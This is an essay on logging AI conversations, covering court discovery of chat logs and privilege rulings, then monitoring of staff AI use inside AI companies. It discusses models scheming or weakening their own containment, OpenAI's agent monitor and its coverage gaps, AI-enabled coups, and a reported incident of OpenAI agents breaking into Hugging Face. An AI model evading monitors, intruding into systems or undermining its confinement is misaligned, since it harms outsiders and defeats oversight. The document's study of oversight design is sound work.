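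Chat logs have appeared in few published cases so far. *Your AI chats could be used in court* (Bradbury, 2026) cites a Washington Post count of 12 legal cases that used chat histories. The true number is probably higher, because most arguments over documents end without a published ruling.

### How a copyright case reached deleted chats

The largest demand for AI logs came from a lawsuit to which the users were not parties. The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI for training its models on their articles, and wanted chat logs to see whether ChatGPT was reproducing those articles for users. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling discovery, ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted. The order did not affect customers with zero data retention, since OpenAI had no logs of theirs to keep.

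OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, after 136 days. The company could return to its usual deletion schedule, but it had to keep what it had already set aside for the case. If the example agency were under a similar order for 136 days, its store would grow from about 100,000 conversations to about 550,000. Staff who had typed freely because the agency promised to delete everything within a month would have no say in whether their conversations were kept.

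The publishers then asked for the chats themselves. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a de-identified sample of 20 million. OpenAI had wanted to search the sample and produce only the relevant chats. It told the court that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case, which would leave fewer than 2,000 that did. Wang rejected this approach because chats that contain no news articles also bear on OpenAI's fair use defence. The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order on 5 January 2026.

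Both judges accepted that users had a privacy interest but thought the safeguards protected it well enough. The sample was a small part of tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details from it, and a protective order would limit who could read it. Stein also distinguished the chats from secretly wiretapped phone calls, because users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI, which held them lawfully.

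That reasoning is more convincing for the sample than for the earlier preservation order, because someone who deletes a conversation shared it voluntarily but didn't agree to a permanent record of it. Removing names also protects people less than it seems to, as Li's work on interviews showed. Most of the protection comes from the rule about who may read the sample, and a judge can change that rule.

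The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objects to bulk demands for chatbot logs and wants AI companies to fight them in court. It argues that a search should begin with a suspect. Police who ask for the chats of everyone who typed a certain phrase have no particular suspect and will read many innocent people's private conversations to find one.

The best answer to EFF's objection is that measuring a rate requires a broad sample. The publishers needed to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their work, and the agency needs to know how often its system recommends settling. A rule against all bulk collection would prevent both measurements. But someone measuring a rate rarely needs to remove the text from where it is stored. Software could count the reproduced articles on OpenAI's own machines, and the publishers could check a few hundred of the results by hand. EFF's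 objection is strongest when the person demanding the logs wants to single out individuals.

### Why Heppner's chats with Claude were not privileged

In the autumn of 2025 Bradley Heppner, a finance executive in Dallas, knew that federal prosecutors were investigating him. He had lawyers, but on his own initiative he used Claude to prepare reports on the factual and legal arguments he might make in his defence. When FBI agents arrested him in November, they also searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. His lawyers said the documents were privileged.

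Attorney-client privilege protects a communication only if it was between a client and a lawyer, the client meant it to be confidential and it stayed so, and it was made to obtain or give legal advice. Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, found that the documents in that case failed at least two of these conditions and perhaps all three.

Claude is not a lawyer, and that alone defeated the privilege claim. Rakoff rejected some commentators' argument that this doesn't matter because typing into an AI system is like typing into a word processor. He replied that writing a document in a word processor doesn't make it privileged either.

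In Rakoff's view, Heppner's chats were not confidential because Anthropic told users in its privacy policy that it collected their prompts and Claude's answers, trained on them, and might disclose them to third parties, including regulators. Rakoff also cited Stein's order of 5 January to support the view that users lack "substantial privacy interests" in chats they voluntarily give to an AI platform. Stein's reasoning concerned an anonymised sample in a copyright dispute, and six weeks later Rakoff applied it against a named defendant in a criminal case. That is quite a stretch, since Stein was relying on safeguards that Heppner didn't have.

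Rakoff thought the question of purpose was closer. Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude so that he could talk to them, and he did later share the results. But they conceded that they had not told him to use it. Rakoff therefore asked whether Heppner wanted legal advice from Claude itself, and noted that Claude tells users it can't give any. Sharing the documents with a lawyer afterwards could not make them privileged. If Heppner had typed in anything his lawyers had told him in confidence, he had also given up the privilege over that information.

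Rakoff wrote in the ruling that if a lawyer had directed Heppner to use Claude, Claude might arguably have acted like a trained professional working as the lawyer's agent. US courts have long extended the privilege to such professionals, for example an accountant who helps a lawyer understand a client's books. Rakoff also framed the question around a "publicly available" platform, so he did not decide whether the privilege could apply to a workplace system whose provider had agreed to keep everything confidential.

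It is unclear whether the chats affected the outcome. Law360's *USA v. HEPPNER* reported that Rakoff had suggested at the February hearing that using them at trial could be problematic. A jury convicted Heppner in May. *Public Company CEO And Chairman Convicted Of Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, describes backdated documents and falsified minutes in its account of the trial but no conversations with Claude. Kelly (2026) reports in *GWG’s Heppner hires Puff Daddy’s attorneys as criminal sentencing looms* that the court postponed his sentencing in October without setting a new date, and he reportedly plans to appeal.

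### Why work product can survive where privilege fails

Heppner's lawyers also argued that the documents were work product, meaning material prepared for litigation. This protection is separate from privilege and keeps a side's preparation from its opponent. Because privilege protects a confidential relationship, a client usually loses it by telling a third party what they and their lawyer discussed. Work-product protection survives disclosure to a third party unless the material reaches the opponent or is likely to, and an AI company is rarely the opposing party.

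On 10 February 2026, the day Rakoff announced his decision, a magistrate judge in Michigan reached the opposite result. Sohyon Warner was suing her former employer without a lawyer, and the company demanded everything about her use of AI in the case. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, Patti (2026) refused the demand because it came too late and had little relevance, and added that the material was work product in any case. Warner had not waived that protection by using ChatGPT, because chatbots are "tools, not persons". Patti observed that each side wanted to see the other's thought processes while hiding its own, and protected both sides' thinking.

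These courts disagree about whether the work product doctrine protects only a lawyer's thinking or a litigant's as well. Foley & Lardner, a law firm, says they disagree about whether using AI gives up the protection, but Rakoff did not reach that question. He held that the documents had never been work product, because Heppner's lawyers had neither written nor requested them and they did not reflect the lawyers' strategy at the time.

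The text of the federal civil rules favours Patti. *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* (Roth and Wexler, 2026) points out that the rules protect material prepared "by or for another party or its representative", and a party need not be a lawyer. The criminal rules similarly shield documents made by the defendant. Rakoff answered that the criminal rule limits what a defendant must hand over in discovery, whereas the FBI had taken Heppner's documents under a warrant. That is a fair point about the rule, but it doesn't explain why the broader doctrine should exclude a defendant's own preparation.

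State courts in Texas and New York sided with Patti in June, a day apart. In *Tate Group v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, a principal of the plaintiff company, who was not a lawyer, had discussed the case with ChatGPT. Judge Grant Dorfman read the chats in private and ruled that several logs were protected. He still ordered the company to hand over some pages that were not work product and to disclose any discovery documents it had shared with ChatGPT. The Texas Lawbook cautions that the ruling is a non-final entry in the court's minutes, so it indicates the court's thinking but doesn't settle the question. A federal court in Texas might also decide differently because, according to Roth and Wexler, the federal appeals court covering the state has refused work product protection for material that clients prepare themselves.

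In the New York case, the plaintiffs subpoenaed OpenAI directly for the prompts, uploads and answers that John Recchio, a defendant without a lawyer, had used to draft his court filings, plus any that mentioned the plaintiffs or the dispute. Fischer (2026), in *Assini v Hayward*, quashed the subpoena, so OpenAI did not have to comply. She adopted the reasoning of *Morgan v. V2X*, a federal ruling from Colorado, that people can reasonably expect some privacy when they use an AI system, even though they know a company stores what they type. She did not assess the chats individually, although some that mentioned the plaintiffs may have had little to do with preparing for court. She also warned Recchio that his use of AI was disrupting the case.

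*Morgan* is useful for designing logs because it separates metadata from content. The court accepted that a person without a lawyer can protect their prompts from disclosure, but it ordered the plaintiff to name any AI tool he had used with the other side's confidential documents. Naming the tool did not reveal his strategy. According to Charlotin, whose database tracks rulings on AI prompts, a federal court in New Mexico adopted *Morgan*'s reasoning in April.

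An expert witness gets much less protection. In a pollution case against Shell in Connecticut, the historian Naomi Oreskes testified that she had used AI "as a sieve" to find relevant documents. Her side, the Conservation Law Foundation, said nobody had stored the experimental prompts. In May a magistrate judge ordered the foundation to disclose the prompts her team had used. According to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), the district judge upheld the order in November and said the prompts belong with her report because they form part of the basis for her opinions. The foundation has until 18 December to comply, but it doesn't have a complete record of the prompts it must disclose.

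The rulings fit together better when set out by who was using the AI and why.

| Case | Who used the AI | What the court protected | What it let the other side have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heppner | A criminal defendant with lawyers, on his own initiative | Nothing | About 31 documents |
| Warner | A plaintiff without a lawyer | All records of her AI use | Nothing |
| Morgan | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Prompts, in principle | The name of any tool used with confidential documents |
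| Tate Group | A company principal, in a case with lawyers | Several chat logs | Some pages, and the discovery documents shared with ChatGPT |
| Assini | A defendant without a lawyer | Everything the subpoena sought | Nothing |
| Conservation Law Foundation | An expert witness's team | No prompts used to select documents | Those prompts |

All of these are trial-court decisions, and no appeal court appears to have ruled on the question by early December 2026. Even where work-product protection applies, an opponent can overcome it by showing a substantial need for the material and no reasonable way to get the equivalent elsewhere, although a lawyer's opinions and strategy are much harder to obtain.

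Work-product protection also covers only preparation for litigation. An official who asks an AI system how to reduce a backlog of appeals is doing her ordinary job, so her conversation would probably be neither work product nor privileged in any of these courts. The rulings that protect litigants give almost no protection to most of an agency's log.

### Whether AI conversations should have their own privilege

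In June 2025, three weeks after Wang's preservation order, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a new "AI privilege". He wrote that talking to an AI "should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor". OpenAI had an obvious interest, since it was fighting the order and a privilege would make its product more attractive, but the argument doesn't depend on Altman's motives. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and if they fear that a court will read the conversation, they may not ask for help they need.

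A common defence of existing privileges works less well for chatbots. Supporters often say that these privileges keep very little evidence from courts, because clients would never have made the damaging statements without protection. But many of the ChatGPT users whom Tran and colleagues surveyed discussed their health with it despite their doubts about privacy, so a privilege would hide a great deal of evidence that already exists. A supporter could reply that other people may have held back. Nobody has measured how much more people would disclose if a court could never read their chats, and the case for a broad privilege depends heavily on that.

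The law professor Ira Robbins makes a more basic objection in *Against an AI Privilege*, an essay Rakoff quoted. Robbins argues that every recognised privilege rests on a trusting relationship between people, in which the professional owes the client duties and can be disciplined for breaking them. Claude holds no professional licence that a regulator could revoke. Robbins also thinks a privilege would be unworkable, because people use the same chatbot for recipes, computer code and confessions, and judges would have to work out the purpose of each conversation afterwards. The privilege for people who assist a lawyer under the lawyer's direction already covers the cases Robbins thinks deserve protection.

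Roth and Wexler agree that courts shouldn't protect every conversation with a chatbot, but they think Robbins and Rakoff have misread the existing law. Privilege already covers some conversations with non-lawyers if those conversations are necessary to get a lawyer's help, whether the lawyer or the client arranged them. A client who speaks only Farsi, for example, can bring his own interpreter. By the same logic, a client who uses Claude to turn a confused account of events into something a lawyer can use should at least have the chance to show that he needed it.

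Public defenders in San Francisco recently had so many cases that they risked jail for refusing more. People in civil cases generally have no right to a lawyer, even when they face eviction or the loss of their children. If a rich defendant's lawyer tests arguments on an AI system, the prompts are likely to be work product, but Heppner's case suggests that the prosecution may be able to read the prompts of a poor defendant who does the same thing alone.

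However, "necessary" is a strict standard. One federal appeal court has required the outsider to be "nearly indispensable" and has said that convenience isn't enough. The standard examples involve a skill the lawyer lacked, such as a language or accountancy, whereas an overworked public defender lacks time. Roth and Wexler answer that a lawyer with unlimited time could have learned Farsi, so the old cases were partly about time too. Their argument is clever but would be hard to limit, since almost every lawyer is short of time. They concede that the test might not have helped Heppner, who had plenty of legal help.

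The necessity test also doesn't help people without a lawyer, because it protects steps towards getting a lawyer's advice. They have to rely on work product, as Warner and Recchio did. A clear ruling that work product covers their own preparation would probably help them more than a new privilege.

Roth and Wexler also accept that some chats should remain available as evidence, and give the example of a suspect in two Florida killings who allegedly asked ChatGPT how to conceal the crime. An AI privilege could have an exception for such conversations, as attorney-client privilege does for advice that furthers a crime or fraud. A judge would still have to look at each disputed conversation to decide whether the exception applied, so Robbins's worry about sorting millions of them would remain.

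A broad privilege could also hinder oversight. Suppose a regulator suspects that a chatbot steers people with legal problems towards one firm. The evidence would be in the conversations most likely to be privileged, and each user would have to agree to release theirs. A narrower rule could forbid anyone to use a chat against the person who typed it but let investigators examine the system's side of the conversation. This would address most of what users fear, though it would not satisfy someone who doesn't want a stranger reading about their marriage.

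Federal judges can create a new privilege without Congress if it serves interests important enough to outweigh the loss of evidence, and many state judges have a similar power. None appears to have done so for AI, so an agency writing a logging policy now should assume that the ordinary rules apply.

### Keeping legal work in a separate channel

The agency can give its lawyers, and staff working at their direction, their own accounts on the AI system. Ordinary reviewers could not open the content, and the legal team would decide who could. The lawyers should direct staff in writing before the first prompt, since the lack of such direction defeated Heppner's claim. Inside Class Actions' *A closer look the discoverability of artificial intelligence prompts* (2026) cites two California rulings that treated lawyers' own prompts as work product, so prompts written by lawyers themselves are the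 safest use of AI in litigation.

Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026), guidance from a law firm, also recommends separate accounts for litigation, limits on retention, and a promise from the provider not to train on the data. The conditions set in *Morgan* can be used as contract terms. Before anyone could upload confidential material to an AI system, the provider had to agree not to train on it, to disclose it only where necessary, and to let the user delete it. In 2025 a British tribunal warned lawyers that putting client letters into an open tool such as ChatGPT waives privilege, while using a closed tool avoids the problem. The tribunal's explanation, that ChatGPT places the letters in the public domain, is technically wrong, but it would be unwise for lawyers to ignore the warning.

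An official who asks a personal chatbot a legal question therefore leaves the agency without a record, and a court may also find that she had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality.

The agency has to keep the separate channel small and use it only for real legal work. If it routed every awkward question about appeals through the legal team, a judge would probably see this as ordinary business with a lawyer copied in, and overseers would lose access to the conversations they most need. The agency can reduce this loss of oversight by keeping metadata on the legal channel as it does for everyone else, and by having software under the lawyers' control add each recommendation to the monthly tally without copying the text. If there are very few cases, the totals might reveal something about legal strategy, so the lawyers should check them first.

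The channel also needs a list of every document staff upload. The company in *Tate Group* could keep several chats private but had to disclose the discovery documents it had put into ChatGPT. With such a list, staff could comply with a similar order without opening the conversations. Work for an expert witness needs a different rule. If an agency statistician uses AI to choose which 500 appeals to analyse for a court report, she should save every prompt, because the other side may be entitled to them.

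A court can read the chats in private to decide whether the claimed protection applies, and order the agency to produce any that aren't protected. Privilege doesn't stop a valid search warrant. In June a federal judge in New York refused to block a warrant to OpenAI for the ChatGPT prompts of a defendant named Kim, who had claimed privilege. According to Roth and Wexler, privilege can still limit what investigators read after they seize the material, usually because a separate team or an outside lawyer filters it first.

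### Setting deletion dates before a dispute

Byrne's advice that clinics follow a written deletion policy also suits the agency, as long as it adopts the policy before anyone threatens to sue. Shortening the retention period after a complaint would look like destroying evidence. In the US, an organisation must also stop deleting relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, even if no judge has ordered it to.

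An agency that decides benefit appeals nearly always has a lawsuit pending or likely. If each dispute required it to keep the whole log, it would never delete anything. It should therefore tag each conversation with a case number or subject when staff create it, so that a legal hold can cover only the relevant ones. Suppose a group of claimants challenges how the agency decides whether to settle, and 200 of its conversations a month concern that subject. Over 136 days, a hold on those would keep about 900 conversations, while a hold on everything would keep more than 450,000. The claimants might still ask for everything, but the agency could offer the judge a workable alternative.

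A court can suspend deletion from the day of its order, as Wang did, and can override a user's choice to delete. It cannot restore records the agency has already destroyed, so early deletion under a schedule set in good faith is the only measure here that a later order cannot reverse. But the court can punish the agency for destroying records it had a duty to keep, in serious cases by telling the jury to assume that they were unfavourable to the agency.

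### Limiting what others may do with the log

A contract with the AI provider can forbid training on the log, require the provider to tell the agency about any demand for records, and give the agency time to object. Notice matters a lot, since Recchio could ask the court to quash the subpoena to OpenAI only because he knew about it. An internal rule can keep the log out of appraisals and disciplinary cases unless someone reports serious misconduct.

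These promises bind the people who make them, but a court can override any of them. If a judge orders the agency to produce its log, a contract with a software company won't excuse it from complying, though the agency can ask for a protective order that limits who reads the log and how they use it. A warrant may also come with an order forbidding the provider to tell anyone. The agency should explain this to staff in plain words, because it cannot guarantee that only auditors will ever read their chats.

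A legislature can go further by passing a law for AI oversight modelled on the one that protects patient safety reports. The law could let auditors examine conversations for signs of a biased system while barring anyone from using those conversations against the staff who typed them. It would need exceptions for serious crime, and would have to still let claimants obtain the facts of their own cases from the ordinary file.

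Judges would have to follow such a statute, but they would also interpret it. The Vancouver Clinic's case depended on one judge's reading of the word "administrative", and another judge could read a similar exception more narrowly. A court might also have to set the statute aside if a criminal defendant could not get a fair trial without the log. An agency cannot pass such a law itself, so for now anyone who can persuade a judge that its oversight logs matter can obtain them.

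## Logging staff use inside AI companies

If an official at the example agency gets bad advice from an AI system, the worst they can do is act on it. A researcher at the company that built the system can have an AI agent rewrite the code that trains the next model, which the agency and thousands of other customers will then use. If that model favours settling appeals, the record of what caused this may be in the researcher's log rather than the agency's.

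*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, explains how use inside AI companies differs from public use. Staff may work with versions that have weaker safeguards than the released ones, and can let a model change code, run commands and access critical systems. Companies also give the models more consequential work, especially AI research, and may use their best models this way long before the public or regulators know they exist.

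According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and the agents can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. A full log of those sessions would record nearly everything the company is trying to invent.

The people with the most power over a log of staff use are also among those it most needs to cover. An AI company's chief executive can order changes to the model, the software that monitors it, and the log, whereas the agency's director can change the agency's logging rules but not the model.

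### Adler's argument for logging all internal use

Adler (2025), in *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, argues that AI companies are more like laboratories that handle dangerous germs than car companies, which can drive a faulty prototype around their own campus without endangering anyone outside. AI companies use unreleased models to write security code and to analyse the results of safety tests. Some of that code keeps the model inside the company's computers, so a model that misbehaved while writing it could weaken its own confinement and endanger outsiders before the company had released anything.

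A reader objected that aircraft testing would be a better comparison, since a plane can harm its surroundings only once it flies. Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, replied that he also wanted to convey that a containment breach might be irreversible. The reader agreed with the worry, because AI systems that tidy up code already sometimes remove essential parts.

Adler wants companies, at a minimum, to log all internal use of their frontier models, analyse the logs for signs of problems such as scheming, and follow up on anything worrying. He expects that more capable models will soon also require real-time controls, which could take effect before an urgent problem causes damage.

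He thinks companies should do this even if they fully trust their employees, since the purpose is to catch misbehavior by the model. But the log also records what employees do. If an agent deletes a security check from a program, a reviewer needs the researcher's prompt to know whether she asked for it, just as the agency needed the caseworker's prompt after the wrongly rejected appeals. Because the prompts have to be logged, most of the protection for staff has to come from limits on access to the log.

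Adler expects some companies to resist full monitoring, but thinks they could still take useful steps in the meantime. One likely reason is that monitoring could slow work down, which is a fair objection to checking every action in advance but not to reading logs afterwards. Secrecy is a better reason. Companies already have to guard their code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but logs of research sessions also reveal which ideas failed and why. Deleting routine sessions on a schedule would limit what a thief or a court could obtain, but it would also destroy some evidence about influence that passes from one model to the next.

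### When the person giving the orders is the risk

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, adds a reason for logging that doesn't depend on models being untrustworthy. Seizing power has always required many people to cooperate, and any of them could refuse or tell someone. A chief executive with a workforce of obedient AI systems could have them install a secret loyalty without any other human knowing. A few leaders could also keep the strongest capabilities to themselves.

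The study therefore recommends information security that protects even against senior executives. It also recommends that companies share information about how they use their computing power and let auditors inspect training data and code as well as the finished models. Logging fits these recommendations because a log may be the only record of an order that an executive gives to software, though only if the executive uses a monitored system.

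The study acknowledges that a determined leader could dismantle many of these safeguards on the way to taking power. But it argues that a leader acting alone cannot remove some of them, such as government oversight, and that others would be harder to remove if people understood why they existed. It adds that leaders might never consider a coup unless they saw a clear opportunity. This last point seems to be the strongest argument for logging, because an executive who expects to be logged has to switch the logging off first, and other people may notice.

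These scenarios require AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyber offence, and the study describes such systems as far beyond those of April 2025. But the case for logging executives' AI use doesn't depend on a coup being plausible. An executive could abuse the same power on a smaller scale by quietly having a model's standing instructions changed to favour a business partner. When somebody altered Grok's instructions in 2025, users could see the strange answers, but only the company could find out who had made the change.

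Apollo Research proposes dividing oversight between two bodies. An Internal Deployment Team would handle technical monitoring and human review, and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would supervise decisions about who may use a model and for what. Access would be tiered according to each person's needs. This would separate the people who run the monitor from those who decide what it covers, though both groups would still work within the company.

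### What OpenAI's monitor reads and what people see

In March 2026, OpenAI published an account of how it monitors its internal coding agents. After each session, another model reviews the full context, including everything the agent saw, its reasoning trace and its tool calls, so the monitoring captures nearly all of the session's content.

People see very little of the activity that OpenAI's system monitors. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the system had run for five months and covered tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 sessions set off moderate alerts, many of them from OpenAI's deliberate tests, and no real session reached the highest severity. OpenAI's safety oversight and security investigation teams reviewed the escalated cases.

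If "tens of millions" means 20 million, about one session in 20,000 produced a moderate alert. At that rate, reviewers at the example agency would open five of its 100,000 monthly conversations. The agency would probably have to open more, because slanted advice is harder for software to recognise than a coding agent doing something it shouldn't. OpenAI's numbers show that an organisation can record nearly all sessions and have people read very few of them. The numbers are less useful for judging how exposed staff are, because a count of alerts leaves out sessions opened for other reasons, such as an inquiry into a leak.

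*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week outside check of how much agent activity OpenAI's monitoring system covered as of 21 July. OpenAI estimated that under 0.1% of its internal coding traffic was outside the system's reach, mostly from bespoke or local setups. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports METR's estimate that 99.2% of traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring. For agents that used the company's stronger models through the Responses API, a general-purpose interface, METR's estimate was roughly 75% to 94%, with a lot of uncertainty in both directions.

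These figures don't contradict OpenAI's, since they describe different traffic at a later date, but they show how much the results depend on what a company counts. Even the best of them leaves out many sessions, since 0.1% of 20 million is 20,000 and 0.8% is 160,000. The missing sessions are also unlikely to be random, because the people with unusual setups may well be specialists with unusual access. An executive who plans something in an ordinary chat window wouldn't appear in statistics about coding agents.

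*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends that companies report the monitored share for each type of deployment and the delay between an attack and its detection. It also describes OpenAI's evidence for its monitor's accuracy as weak. The monitor flagged every session that employees had independently reported, but this would show little if employees notice only the obvious cases.

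### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (July 2025) found no public plan from Anthropic for controlling its own models internally and no safeguards in place. Anthropic had promised only that once AI could fully do the work of junior researchers, the company would make a case that its precautions, which might include monitoring, were adequate. Google DeepMind had published an early sketch of a plan without technical details.

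Anthropic has since also disclosed how often its monitors flag staged attacks, which are transcripts that researchers construct to look like a model misbehaving. GovAI points out that a later filter can discard a flagged transcript, and that Anthropic doesn't report how many staged attacks reach a human reviewer. Outsiders therefore can't work out how many real attacks would.

As far as GovAI knew, no company except Anthropic and OpenAI had published anything about this kind of after-the-fact monitoring. Google DeepMind has been more forthcoming with evaluators than with the public. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all worked with METR on a study of the risks from newly trained models inside the companies. Adler advised outsiders to assume that a company can't see all its internal AI use unless it says otherwise. That is still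 sensible advice about Google DeepMind, although its silence is only weak evidence that it keeps no logs.

### What staff stand to lose

An AI company that logs staff use also logs employees whose job is to find fault with the company. A safety researcher might ask a model whether a planned release breaks the company's safety policy, or how to word an objection to the release. If logging deters her from asking, the company may miss a warning that its monitoring software would never have produced.

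In 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns about risk. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the signatories gave few details, which made their warning hard to assess. With this kind of secrecy, outsiders have to decide whether to believe the company or its critics without seeing the critics' evidence.

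A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 made the problem more pressing. At the end of September, the company's president signed a White House accord under which each AI company would work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Two days later, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, one of whom had been a point of contact for an organisation investigating the Hugging Face incident. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary by Koch with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), gives both accounts. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. The researchers denied going beyond their jobs, and one said he had heard that the company distrusted him for "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

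ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI called the fired researchers' conduct a breach of trust and denied firing them for raising safety concerns. In a letter quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the researchers wrote that the affair had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Koch and the other two authors campaign for whistleblowers or have worked with them, so they aren't neutral. Outsiders can't tell from the public statements who is right.

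None of these accounts depends on logs of what the researchers asked an AI system. The dispute matters for logging because a company and its safety staff can sincerely disagree about whether a conversation with an evaluator was authorised. A searchable record of everything those staff had asked or drafted with an AI system would give the company a large advantage in such a dispute. It could also reveal who was considering a complaint before they had decided whether to make one.

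AI companies have secrets to protect, and a stolen model could be dangerous, so a complete ban on using logs in leak inquiries would be hard to defend. A company could require approval from someone outside management for each search of a named person's sessions, limit the search to the suspected leak, and tell the person afterwards. Replacing names with codes would help less than it does at the agency, because if only four people work on a project, anyone who reads a session can guess who wrote it.

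Companies could also leave some AI use unlogged. The danger that justifies recording everything comes from unreleased models and wide permissions. A public model with no access to the company's code or tools gives employees, including any with bad intentions, nothing they couldn't already get on their phones. If the company offered such a model without storing the content of conversations, staff could use it to think through a concern or draft a complaint without giving confidential material to a competitor's chatbot.

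### Showing outsiders the records without the secrets

METR investigated the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It had about 1,300 transcripts with full reasoning traces and a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that METR lacked some messages sent by other routes, small parts of most transcripts, exact times for individual actions, and any transcripts of the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

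OpenAI gave the investigators generous access for an outside group, but it set the terms. It defined the dates in scope and could remove any non-public information from the report except the high-level terms of the engagement. To protect its intellectual property, it limited the investigators to thirty direct quotations from reasoning traces, so they had to paraphrase others. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. That assurance is quite credible because readers can see who gave it, and it would be much less credible coming from OpenAI alone.

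Investigators also can't learn everything about an incident from transcripts. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to be able to find out which safeguards were active and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. For that, a company has to keep a history of its training runs alongside the sessions and be able to match the two.

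*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a register of decisions that would cover every programme that deploys frontier systems. Secrecy rules could hide an entry's contents but not its existence. An AI company could apply the same rule to its logs by publishing how many internal sessions it recorded, how many went unmonitored, and how often anyone opened an executive's logs, without revealing its research.

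### Who should hold the key to executives' logs

Executives have good reasons to want confidentiality, since they discuss mergers, redundancies and legal advice. Few companies would accept a rule that let a junior analyst browse those discussions. But if executives or people who answer to them control access, the log can't serve the purpose proposed in the study of coups, and anyone else who might control access has a weakness too.

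| Keyholder | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Company security team | Knows the systems and can act within minutes | Reports to the people it might have to investigate |
| Safety researchers | Know what a corrupted model would look like | The company can dismiss them |
| Internal auditors who report to the board | Have standing authority inside the company | Directors may be close to the chief executive |
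| Outside evaluator | The chief executive can't fire its staff | The company can end a voluntary arrangement |
| Government regulator | Can compel access, if the law allows it | Officials might want the same power for themselves |

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar treat the last weakness as a real risk, since they count heads of state among the people most likely to misuse advanced AI. The literature on company oversight hasn't settled the question either. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues that auditors could check a company's governance as well as its models, but leaves to future research how internal audit, safety teams, outside evaluators and the board should divide the work.

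A company can share control of its logs among several overseers. Cryptographers have long known how to split a key into parts so that a fixed number of them will open a file and any smaller number is useless. The company could give one part each to its internal auditors, an outside evaluator and a regulator, with none for its executives, and require any two parts to open the logs.

Suppose there is a probability *p* that any one holder would agree to open the log improperly, and that the three decide independently. The chance that at least two would agree is

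*P* = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

If *p* is 10%, *P* is 2.8%, compared with 10% for a single keyholder. If each holder also has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a justified request, the chance that at least two refuse and block it is also 2.8%. Requiring all three parts would cut the chance of an improper opening to 0.1%, but any one holder could then block an investigation, and the chance of wrongly blocking a justified request would rise to about 27%. Requiring two of the three parts seems the better compromise. These figures assume that the holders decide independently, which is optimistic, since a powerful chief executive might influence the auditors and also decide whether to renew the evaluator's contract.

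A key is no use if somebody has altered the log. The company can make any change detectable by computing a hash of each day's records and sending it to the evaluator. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if anyone edits even one word of the records, and it reveals nothing about their contents. If the keyholders open the log two years later and its hash doesn't match the one the evaluator received, they know someone has changed the log.

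A hash can't expose a session that the system never recorded. To detect unrecorded sessions, the evaluator could compare the computing power the models used with the amount the logged sessions should have needed. This comparison would be too rough to detect a few short prompts, but it would show a gap if someone retrained a model or ran thousands of unlogged agents.

The keyholders should also agree beforehand on what justifies opening a session. Reasonable grounds would include an unexplained change to a model's training data or standing instructions, or an order to exempt an account from monitoring. Software could check executives' sessions for these, as it does everyone else's, but send the alerts to the keyholders instead of the company's security team. Confidential work such as planning a merger would not trigger an alert. A cautious executive could still avoid detection by giving an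 order aloud to a trusted engineer, but the engineer would then know about it.

### Making nearly all AI research public

A far more radical proposal, total research transparency, would open the records to everyone. It is part of a plan in which the United States and China agree to limit AI development and must verify each other's compliance. Companies would do their AI research in special data centres. Model weights and some training data would stay in a database that no human could read directly. Nearly everything else, including code, prompts and model reasoning traces, would go into a second database, where anything could become public on request.

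The plan would cap the data leaving each centre at about one megabyte a second to stop anyone from smuggling out the model weights. That is roughly 86 gigabytes a day, enough for several million ordinary chats, so the cap would do little to keep researchers' conversations private.

Supporters of open records argue that governments now depend for technical advice on employees of the companies they want to regulate. With open records, academics and rival companies could check safety claims, and a company or government that wanted to misuse its models would have to hide the misuse from thousands of readers instead of a few overworked auditors. The main drawback is that new algorithms would spread to secret projects elsewhere. Supporters very roughly estimate that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak, compared with about 47% under a more restricted version in which auditors work inside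 the secure site and release redacted reports, and about 14% if the researchers also had to stay on site.

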